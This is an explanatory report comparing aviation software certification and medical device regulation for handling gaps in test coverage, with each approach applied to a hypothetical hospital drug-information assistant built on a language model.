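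For uses like these, 300 well-sampled questions can support a useful reliability claim. If pharmacists found no more than eight wrong answers among them, the hospital could claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2% would pass this test about 85% of the time. One with a true failure rate of 5% would give about 15 wrong answers on average and would usually fail.

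Human checking can reduce the number of tests needed to show that the service meets a stricter target. Suppose the hospital will accept nurses acting on at most one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions. Without checking, it would need 2,995 tests with no dangerous answers. If nurses catch at least 90% of dangerous answers, the assistant's rate of dangerous answers only has to be below 1%, which takes 299 tests with no dangerous answers to show. The hospital could test the 90% catch rate by showing nurses 29 dangerous answers mixed in with good ones and confirming that they catch all 29. Passing both sets of tests would give at least 90% confidence that the service meets the target.

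The 29 answers have to be typical of the dangerous answers the model actually gives. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. A nurse and a model may not fail independently, because both may struggle with an unfamiliar drug. Pharmacists could collect real dangerous answers by asking the model hard questions. Invented errors would be easier to obtain, but nurses would probably find them easier to spot.

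Pan and colleagues would also count a referral to a person as a success when the system recognizes that it can't support an answer. Under this rule, the hospital can reduce failures without a better model, but an assistant that referred every question would never fail and would be useless. So the hospital should set a separate target for how many questions the assistant answers itself.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring software reliability is practical only in some cases, so standards are unlikely to require it. Developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk. Measurement is practical for the hospital's assistant, since a pharmacist can mark 299 answers in about two working days.

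At a rate of one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions, nurses would still act on about 73 dangerous answers a year. If a single one could kill a patient, the hospital might reasonably want a rate hundreds of times lower, and a few hundred tests would be far too few to confirm it.

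## How does aircraft certification handle what testing did not cover?

Aviation authorities approve software whose failure could kill everyone on board, although testing alone cannot show that it fails as rarely as they require. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, therefore requires developers of critical programs not only to pass tests but also to find the code those tests never ran, explain why it didn't run, and resolve the cause. Benchmark developers have no such duty for the subjects they leave out.

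### From failure severity to tests

Under DO-178C, safety engineers first list an aircraft's functions and work out what harm could result if each one failed. They then use that harm to give the software behind each function a level from A to E. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) gives examples for an autonomous aircraft. The pitch angle function is at level A because a wrong angle could be catastrophic, while runway detection is at level C.

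| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Acceptable rate per flight hour | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Below 1 in 1 billion | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Below 1 in 10 million | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Below 1 in 100,000 | Statement |
| D | Minor | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | None |

The rates apply to the aircraft's functions. At a higher level, software developers must satisfy more objectives and independent reviewers do more checking, but developers don't have to prove that the software alone meets the rates.

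Developers write requirements for what the software must do, refine them into detailed ones, and write code to match. Testers derive their tests from the requirements rather than from the code. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes two checks on these tests. Reviewers first confirm that the tests adequately exercise every requirement. Engineers then measure which parts of the code the tests ran, a measurement called structural coverage.

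### Three measures of structural coverage

Imagine a warning system with one requirement. The alarm must sound when the wheels are up and the aircraft is below 500 feet, or when the crew press a test button. In code, this is a decision with three conditions:

(A and B) or C

where A means the wheels are up, B means the aircraft is below 500 feet, and C means someone is pressing the button.

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement in the program at least once. If the program contains only this decision and an instruction to sound the alarm, one test in which the alarm sounds is enough. Decision coverage also requires every decision to come out both true and false, so it needs a second test in which the alarm stays silent.

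Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests can do this here, each named for its values of A, B and C in order, with T for true and F for false.

| Test | Wheels up? | Below 500 feet? | Button pressed? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Yes | Yes | No | Alarm |
| FTF | No | Yes | No | Silence |
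| TFF | Yes | No | No | Silence |
| TFT | Yes | No | Yes | Alarm |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and give different results, so A affects the result by itself. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C.

TTF and FTF alone would achieve decision coverage, but a faulty program that checked only the wheels would pass both. It would fail TFF by sounding the alarm at 10,000 feet. Trying every combination for a decision with ten independent conditions would take 1,024 tests, while MC/DC can take as few as 11.

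### When tests leave code unexercised

Suppose the measurement shows that no test ran a block of code that mutes the alarm. An engineer could easily write a test that runs it, and coverage would rise to 100%. But without a requirement, the engineer wouldn't know whether the alarm *should* go silent, so the test couldn't show that the code is right. DO-178C instead makes the team find out why the requirements-based tests missed the block. There are four possible explanations:

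| Explanation | Example | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A test is missing | A requirement lets the crew mute the alarm, but nobody tested it | Add a test for that requirement |
| A requirement is missing | A programmer saw that crews would need a mute button, but nobody wrote this down | Write the requirement, assess its effect on safety and test it |
| The code should not exist | The block is left over from an earlier product | Remove it and check whether anything needs retesting |
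| Developers deactivated the code on purpose | Only another model of aircraft uses the block | Show that it can't run by accident here, and test it in any approved configuration that uses it |

A missing requirement may be the most valuable discovery, because it means the program does something the safety engineers never considered. That behavior might be dangerous even if the code works as the programmer intended. Leftover code is also a risk, since an unforeseen combination of inputs might cause it to run.

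Aircraft engineers can find untested code by comparing the tests with the code, which exists independently of them. If they delete a test, coverage falls or stays the same. A benchmark score is the share of the benchmark's own items that a model answers correctly, so it doesn't reveal missing subjects, such as pharmacy in MMLU. Leaving out a subject can even raise the score. GPT-3's MMLU average would have been higher without College Chemistry, where it scored 26%.

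The hospital could use the same method if it first listed the kinds of question it expects its assistant to answer. It would then have to add test questions for each untested kind or decide that the assistant shouldn't answer that kind. It might also find that the assistant does things nobody asked for, such as suggesting a diagnosis when a nurse mentions a symptom. The hospital would then have to either prevent that behaviour or approve and test it.

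### What full coverage leaves unproved

Critics of structural coverage point out that running a piece of code doesn't show that it is correct. The alarm provides an example. Suppose a programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes

A and (B or C)

This program passes all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. But pressing the test button does nothing when the aircraft is on the ground with the wheels down. Testers who worked from the requirement might well have caught the mistake by pressing the button on the ground, where crews would probably use it, but the coverage figure alone would not have shown that this test was missing.

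*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) cites an older model by Voas that explains why tests can run faulty code without finding the fault. To find a fault, a test must run the faulty code, the fault must produce a wrong value, and that value must affect something the tester can see. Coverage guarantees only the first of these conditions. For example, if a program doubles a number when it should square it, a test with the number 2 runs the faulty code but still gives the right answer, 4.

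Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If the developers forgot both the requirement for a test button and the code for it, the program could still reach 100% coverage. And coverage doesn't measure how often each part of the program runs in service, which an operational profile would show.

These are good reasons not to treat full coverage as proof that software works, but coverage is still useful to engineers. It is most useful below 100%, when it shows them where their evidence is missing and they have to investigate.

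### Why the measure fails for neural networks

Tests of a trained neural network, including a language model, can reach full code coverage almost immediately because its program mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned from data and multiplies by. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input was enough to run 100% of a neural network's code.

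In ordinary software, as Durand and colleagues explain, engineers can link each requirement to the lines that implement it and the tests that check those lines, which helps them rule out extraneous code. They can't link a requirement to particular weights among the millions in a neural network, so they can't find and remove an unwanted behaviour as they could a block of unexplained code.

Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to satisfy the existing standard, DO-178C, at level D. They treat the trained network as a set of detailed requirements, for which the standard has no objectives at that level. Developers still have to write and test high-level requirements. This approach makes approval possible for minor functions because the standard requires less at level D, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

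The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a similar first step. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins documented the network's design, training data, test results and intended operating conditions, and the FAA approved the company's method for showing compliance. The hospital's assistant also only gives advice, but a wrong dose could do far more harm than an inefficient altitude.

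### Operational design domains

For more critical functions, regulators want developers to measure coverage of the conditions in which the network will operate, instead of coverage of its code. An operational design domain is the stated conditions under which engineers design a system to work and a regulator approves it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes such a domain with three groups of parameters: the environment (such as temperature and rain), the aircraft's operation (such as speed and altitude), and the health of its systems (such as whether a sensor has failed).

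Their example is a function that works during takeoff, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little data on takeoffs below sea level, so they specify that the network may be used only at or above sea level.

Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. To resolve this missing requirement, the developers must either exclude those aircraft or extend the limit. The domain can also lack a whole parameter. Kaakai and colleagues call data "novelty" if they appear to be inside the domain only because its description omits something important. At the hospital, a question about an adult's dose of a common drug might look routine until someone notices that the domain's description omits kidney function.

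The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in the second issue of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, in March 2024. At level 1 the AI assists a person, and at level 2 the two work as a team. The paper introduces learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the finished model. One of its expected ways of showing compliance, as quoted by Stefani and colleagues, is "coverage of the whole ODD [operational design domain] by the test data set" with sufficient completeness and representativeness.

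A complete data set covers every part of the domain, including its edges, while a representative one has roughly the same mix of conditions as real use. A random sample of the hospital's questions would be representative but could miss rare topics. Using an equal number of questions on every topic would be more complete but would give the rare ones too much weight. Durand and colleagues aim for both by adding rare cases to the test set and weighting them by how often they occur. They also have a separate team keep the test data from the developers, which would prevent the contamination that affects public benchmarks.

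Once the system is in service, something has to notice when conditions leave the domain. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this using recorded conditions that engineers know to be inside it. Each recorded condition gives a new one a closeness score between 0 and 1, and the method combines them:

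*α* = 1 − (1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂)…(1 − *α*ₙ)

If two recorded conditions give scores of 0.5 and 0.4 and all others give 0, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The new condition counts as inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using a separate set of known conditions, so that it wrongly excludes only a small share of them. A monitor based on this total could warn the crew or hand control to a simpler system.

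Monitoring has to cover more than individual inputs. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what their system should not be used for, whether their evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how they will detect declining performance or data drift. A hospital couldn't answer any of these questions from a model's benchmark accuracy by subject.

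### Measuring coverage in many dimensions

EASA's concept paper doesn't specify how to show that test data cover a whole domain. The number of combinations to cover grows very quickly with the number of parameters, and ten parameters with ten intervals each give 10 billion. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose a method that removes irrelevant combinations and lists those that remain untested.

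They applied it to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending. Five quantities describe each encounter:

| Quantity | Range | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the two aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32, reduced to 1 |
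| Time until the aircraft are closest | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine options | 9, reduced to 1 |

The full grid has 55,296,000 cells. The researchers reduced it to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by ignoring the previous advice. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft could not come within 100 feet of each other vertically in the time left. With *t* seconds left, the largest altitude difference that still matters, in feet, is the smaller of 1,500 and

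100 + 3,200 × *t*/60

With 10 seconds left, for example, they could ignore an aircraft more than about 633 feet above or below. They also removed encounters in which the two aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 cells.

Existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data, but these covered only 2,001 (2.62%) of the remaining cells. The low figure isn't surprising, because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the domain, but it shows that the amount of data is a poor guide to coverage. The method also lists the 74,415 empty cells, which engineers can turn into new simulations, much as they would investigate code that no test had run.

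Stefani and colleagues say their method keeps every safety-relevant combination, but whether it does depends on the assumptions they made before removing any. By far the largest reduction came from assuming that the other aircraft flies level. Even if engineers filled all 76,416 cells, they would have no evidence about an aircraft climbing toward their own. Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also debatable, because bad advice could send them back toward each other. The method's strength is that it makes these choices visible, so a reviewer can dispute them.

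A cell counts as covered once it contains a single data point, even if the system gave bad advice there. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety". They suggest planting faults to see whether the tests in each cell would catch them.

### Rules still in preparation

Europe's rules for AI in aviation are not yet final. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for them, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. According to EASA's summary, the proposal would create detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or work with people. A second proposal is to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026.

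The comment period on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which extends to more AI techniques and to systems that work with little or no human involvement. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or its second proposal.

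The industry standard meant to support these rules is also late. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and the US-based SAE International are writing it together as ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The working group next meets on 7 December.

When the first version appears, it will apply only to levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will initially not accept machine learning in software at those levels. They also report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished product. Benchmarks evaluate the finished product, but the FAA also wants applicants to define the valid inputs and show that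 their data cover them.

### Can open-ended language have such a domain?

The hospital could define a domain that covers the topics staff ask about, but not every way they might phrase a question. Stefani and colleagues' method needs parameters with a natural order, such as altitude. It excludes purely categorical parameters, and a drug's name is one. If a system gives good advice at relative altitudes of 400 and 430 feet, it probably also does so at 415. But there is no drug halfway between warfarin and ibuprofen, so correct answers about those two are weak evidence that the system will be right about a third.

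The hospital could still list combinations. With 500 drugs, five age groups, four levels of kidney function and six kinds of question, the list would have 60,000 combinations. Pharmacists would need 3,000 hours to mark one answer for each, at three minutes per answer. They could remove many combinations, for example by ignoring kidney function for drugs whose dose doesn't depend on it. Drug interactions would add more, since 500 drugs form 124,750 pairs. Even if the hospital tested only a small share of the combinations, it would have a list of what it hadn't tested, which no benchmark profile provides.

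But one answer per cell would be weak evidence, because staff can phrase each question in many ways, and a model's success often depends on the wording. A nurse might also leave out the patient's weight, ask two things at once, or refer to an earlier answer. The hospital could add parameters for some of these variations, but it couldn't list every variation.

Monitoring would be harder than in an aircraft, where an altimeter gives a number that software can compare with a limit. If a nurse types "can she have her usual with the new patch?", the monitor has to identify which drugs the nurse means before it can check whether the question is inside the domain. It might misread the question for the same reason the assistant would.

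The hospital could avoid much of this by replacing the text box with a form in which staff choose the drug, the kind of question and the patient's details from menus. The form could require the patient's weight, and its designers would know every possible combination in advance. But staff couldn't ask anything the designers hadn't foreseen, and the ability to answer such questions is a large part of what makes a language model useful.

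As a compromise, the hospital could accept typed questions but have the assistant answer only those about listed drugs and tasks and refer the rest to a pharmacist. The hospital would then also have to test the referrals, using a separate random sample of questions from outside the domain.

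## How does medical regulation handle what studies did not cover?

Medical regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, authorise a device for an intended use rather than certifying it as good at medicine in general. The intended use states the device's purpose, patients, users and setting. If a manufacturer's studies left out children, for example, the authorisation can leave them out too.

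### Intended use in practice

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It is intended for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and clinics have to take the photographs with one particular camera. The manufacturer had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. According to the FDA's announcement, it was right for 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of the others. The FDA also told clinics not to use it on pregnant patients, because the disease can progress very rapidly in pregnancy.

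Naming the camera matters because eye-disease models with nearly identical test scores can perform differently on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data, as D'Amour and colleagues found.

The FDA requires more evidence for riskier devices. Many devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer only has to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. A device's intended use limits what the manufacturer may claim, but US doctors can generally use an authorised device for something else if they think it will help a patient.

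The intended use of the hospital's assistant might be to help nurses, doctors and pharmacists on adult wards look up doses and interactions for a list of 300 drugs. A clinical score on MMLU matches none of these details. The hospital also can't be sure that the FDA would regulate the assistant. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the agency still hasn't explained which generative AI functions count as devices. MedTech Dive gives the example of Dexcom, which added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no submission to the FDA.

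### Five ways to handle a gap

In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the data behind a device, report its performance in relevant subgroups, and tell users about known limitations. The guidance includes an example model card, which is a short standard summary of these facts. The table shows five common responses to gaps in the evidence and how each might apply to the hospital's assistant.

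| Gap | Response | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence on a group of patients | Narrow the claim | Exclude questions about children |
| An average that could hide a weak subgroup | Analyse the subgroup separately | Report accuracy on kidney failure |
| A situation that nobody studied but users may meet | Warn users | State that nobody tested questions about infusions |
| Future versions of the software | Limit changes to an agreed plan | Repeat a fixed set of tests before each update |
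| Failures too rare for the study to find | Monitor the device after release | Have pharmacists review a sample of answers |

Narrowing the claim is the most dependable response if the software enforces it. A nurse on a night shift is unlikely to remember a warning in a manual, but she can't overlook a block on questions about children. However, excluded patients then get no benefit from the device, even if it would have worked well for them.

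Subgroup analysis works only if the study included enough people from the subgroup. The 13 or so kidney-failure questions in the earlier example would be too few, so the manufacturer would have to collect more or narrow the claim.

The draft guidance still doesn't seem to be final. An FDA agenda puts the final version on the agency's B-list, the topics it will get to if resources allow. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that AI was among the guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even final guidance would not be binding, though a manufacturer that ignored its recommendations would have to persuade the FDA in some other way.

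The guidance on changes is further along, as the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* became final in August 2025. A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible risks. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each.

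Suppose the assistant's supplier had a plan that allowed it to add drugs to the list if each new version passed a fixed test. The supplier could add an antibiotic under the plan, but it would need a new submission before the assistant could write prescriptions, because that would go beyond the intended use.

These plans work less well when the manufacturer doesn't control the underlying model. The company that sells the assistant may rent its language model from another company, which can update the model at any time. Covington reports that the FDA has asked for ideas on how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

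The European Union has a similar system. Its Medical Device Regulation uses the term "intended purpose", and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs review by an independent organisation called a notified body. Manufacturers must evaluate the clinical evidence before release and keep collecting it afterwards. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, but these did not yet apply in late 2026.

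### What manufacturers disclose

Public documents often do not show which patients a medical device was tested on. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices. Only 505 summaries (55.9%) reported a clinical performance study, and another 218 stated that none had been done. Of the 505, 28.7% gave results by sex and 23.2% addressed age groups. Separate results for men and women were therefore available for only about one in six of all the devices.

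*A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) found even larger omissions. Of the summaries for 692 devices, 3.6% reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 81.6% left out patients' ages. *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed public documents for 130 devices. The documents for 93 devices didn't report a test at more than one site, and those for only 17 mentioned that the manufacturer had considered performance in demographic subgroups.

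These reviews cover only public documents, which may contain much less than the FDA's reviewers saw. Manufacturers also send the agency confidential data, so a subgroup result missing from the public documents may still have been calculated. Some devices, such as software that only sharpens images, have little need for a clinical study. But a hospital can't use confidential results. If its patients are much older than average, for example, it needs to know how old the study's patients were.

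Medical regulation therefore has good methods for handling gaps in study coverage, but the public sees them applied unevenly. A manufacturer can word the intended use carefully and still give buyers too little information to judge whether the evidence fits their patients. The model card in the FDA's draft would help if manufacturers filled it in.

### A trial inside the screening programme

A trial in Sweden's national breast cancer screening programme is one of the best examples of testing a system where it would be used. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist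 read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest risk scores.

Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, without raising more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. Screening missed some of these, so they are a good test of whether AI finds the tumours that matter. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, so the rate was 12% lower with AI. With counts this small, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 cases, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. It was designed to show that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

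The trial tested the software, the radiologists and the division of work between them together, on the women who came for screening. A benchmark of stored mammograms could show how often the software spots a tumour, but not whether radiologists would trust its findings or whether one reader with AI could safely replace two.

The result still applies only to a specific intended use, with one AI system in one country. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the comparison with two readers doesn't show what AI would add there. Most of the saving in workload would also disappear. An American hospital would have to run a new study or argue carefully from the Swedish one.

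### A pilot that loosens in stages

Utah is testing an AI system with far less evidence in advance, but with tight limits on what it may do. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its app issues first prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the app can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Patients must be at least 18. They answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

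ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation |

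*Becker's Hospital Review* describes the third-stage sample as weekly instead of monthly. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

These targets are reasonable for a low-risk treatment, but less strict than they may sound. An app whose prescriptions agree with doctors' 90% of the time in the long run would have about a 6% chance of agreeing on at least 95 out of 100. At 93%, the chance would be 29%. And if none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or one patient in 167. Decades of experience with acne creams make such a rate very unlikely, but the state would have no comparable reason to expect so few serious events with blood thinners.

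The third stage would also miss many errors. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, the 10% sample would contain one of the ten on average, with about a 35% chance of containing none. Reviewing every side effect helps, but a patient whose cream doesn't work may never report it.

The state has been careful not to call this certification. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants the company relief from certain rules for 12 months and states that this "does not constitute an endorsement or approval". The company may not use the relief for services outside its agreed proposal, and its terms of service may not exclude liability for physical harm. If the pilot goes well, it will provide evidence to support acne prescriptions by this app under these conditions, but little evidence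 about the same language model's advice on heart disease.

An earlier Utah pilot uses software from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a similar design, in which a doctor checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called in a letter for the state to suspend the programme immediately, arguing that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing and Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

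The board's point applies to staged pilots generally. A reviewing doctor who sees only the information the software collected may agree with it perfectly while both miss something an examination would have revealed. A 95% agreement rate can't rule out such misses. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected instead that review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This is true, but hospitals also move new doctors from continuous to episodic review, so the disagreement is about how much evidence is needed before review is relaxed and how much harm the remaining mistakes could do.

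Utah has nevertheless continued, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans. On 24 November the state published a draft law that would make some of the rules permanent. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of clinical AI. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, a directive system acts first under an approved written protocol, and an integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The hospital's assistant would probably be assistive. Under the draft, meaningful review requires a provider to evaluate the particular output for the particular patient, so a nurse who glanced at an answer and followed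 it might not meet the definition.

### Doctors take exams, so why not models?

Medical exams test only a sample of what students know, yet society trusts those who pass with a huge range of unforeseen cases. If such exams are enough to license people, a model that does better on them might seem to deserve a licence too.

*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes an article by Bakul Patel, who works on health regulation at Google, and David Blumenthal of Harvard's school of public health. They argue that existing device rules are "ill equipped" to evaluate generative AI in clinical practice, and propose a framework that borrows from the way doctors qualify. It includes supervised practice and regular assessments as well as initial testing, so it doesn't support relying on exam scores alone.

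Exams are only one part of a doctor's training and oversight. US medical students spend much of their last two years with patients, then work under supervision for at least three more years in most specialties. Even fully qualified doctors need a hospital's permission to carry out particular treatments there, so an eye surgeon can't simply start operating on hearts. Colleagues see a doctor's work, patients can complain, and licensing boards can restrict or remove a licence.

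Exam scores seem to predict how well doctors perform. Gray and colleagues (2024) studied 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores With Patient Outcomes*. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. For example, if 4% of the bottom quarter's patients died, about 3.7% of the top quarter's would. Supervisors' ratings of the same doctors at the end of training showed no such relationship.

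*The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini et al., 2014) found something similar for doctors who had trained abroad and then worked in Pennsylvania. Each extra point on a US licensing exam was associated with a 0.2% lower death rate among their patients. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints to Medical Regulatory Authorities* (Tamblyn et al., 2007) followed 3,424 doctors in Canada. Those who communicated poorly with actors playing patients later drew more complaints, even after the researchers adjusted for written exam scores.

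These studies can't prove that better knowledge caused the better results, since high scorers may also be more careful or work in better hospitals. But a dependable correlation, whatever its cause, is useful for deciding whom to license.

The correlation may not hold for models, because everyone in these studies was a doctor who had finished years of training. Among them, a higher exam score distinguishes a better doctor from a slightly worse one. The studies don't show how well the exam would predict the performance of someone who had memorized the textbooks but never met a patient, and a language model is in some ways more like that person than like a trained doctor.

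Exam writers also leave out abilities they can take for granted in any candidate. They have little reason to test whether a doctor will notice that a patient's weight is missing, or give the same answer the next day. A model may lack these abilities and still get a top score. It may also have seen the exam questions in training. The study by Bean, Payne and colleagues suggested that a model's exam scores may be a poor guide to how well people do with its help.

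Mistakenly licensing a model can also harm more people than mistakenly licensing a doctor, because a doctor with a dangerous gap in their knowledge harms only their own patients, while a model can give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it. A supplier can replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor who passed an exam last year is still recognizably the same doctor.

A hospital can ask a model 10,000 questions, repeat each in several wordings and inspect every answer, which is more testing than any doctor would accept. It can also keep using the exact version it tested. Testing could therefore justify more confidence in a model than an exam does in a doctor, provided the tests resemble the work.

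### The FDA's competency proposal

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that takes the comparison with doctors seriously. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency says it doesn't propose any change in policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes its approach as modelled on medical training, licensing, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. The stages correspond roughly like this:

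| For a doctor | For a generative AI device |
|---|---|
| Licensing exam | Benchmarking of the finished product |
| Supervised practice | Clinical confirmation |
| Permission for particular treatments | Intended use |
| Continuing review | Monitoring after release |

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's detailed summary, quotes the FDA as wanting to evaluate the final product as users will meet it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". An MMLU profile describes only the foundation model, which is the general-purpose model underneath a product. The hospital's assistant might add a drug database, instructions and a filter to that model, and any of these could make the assistant better or worse.

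The proposed benchmarking has ten elements, including clinical knowledge. Others are recognizing emergencies, staying within the intended scope, admitting uncertainty, asking follow-up questions, calculating doses by weight and kidney function, and giving consistent answers to reworded questions, as well as results for different groups of patients and users. A multiple-choice exam in clinical subjects would mostly test clinical knowledge and perhaps part of the dose calculation.

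The amount of evidence a device needs would depend on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while advice on adjusting insulin would rank high, even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower its rank. The hospital's assistant would fall at several levels of risk, because a wrong answer about a cream's storage temperature might do little harm, but a wrong answer about a dose in kidney failure could do a lot.

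The agency acknowledges that benchmarks may not show how a device will perform in real care, so it adds clinical confirmation. The options range from replaying old cases to a prospective study, which follows patients from the start. One cheaper option is shadow deployment, in which the device works on live cases but nobody treating the patient sees its output. The hospital could give the assistant the questions that staff phone in to pharmacists, keep its answers hidden from staff, and compare them with the pharmacists' answers.

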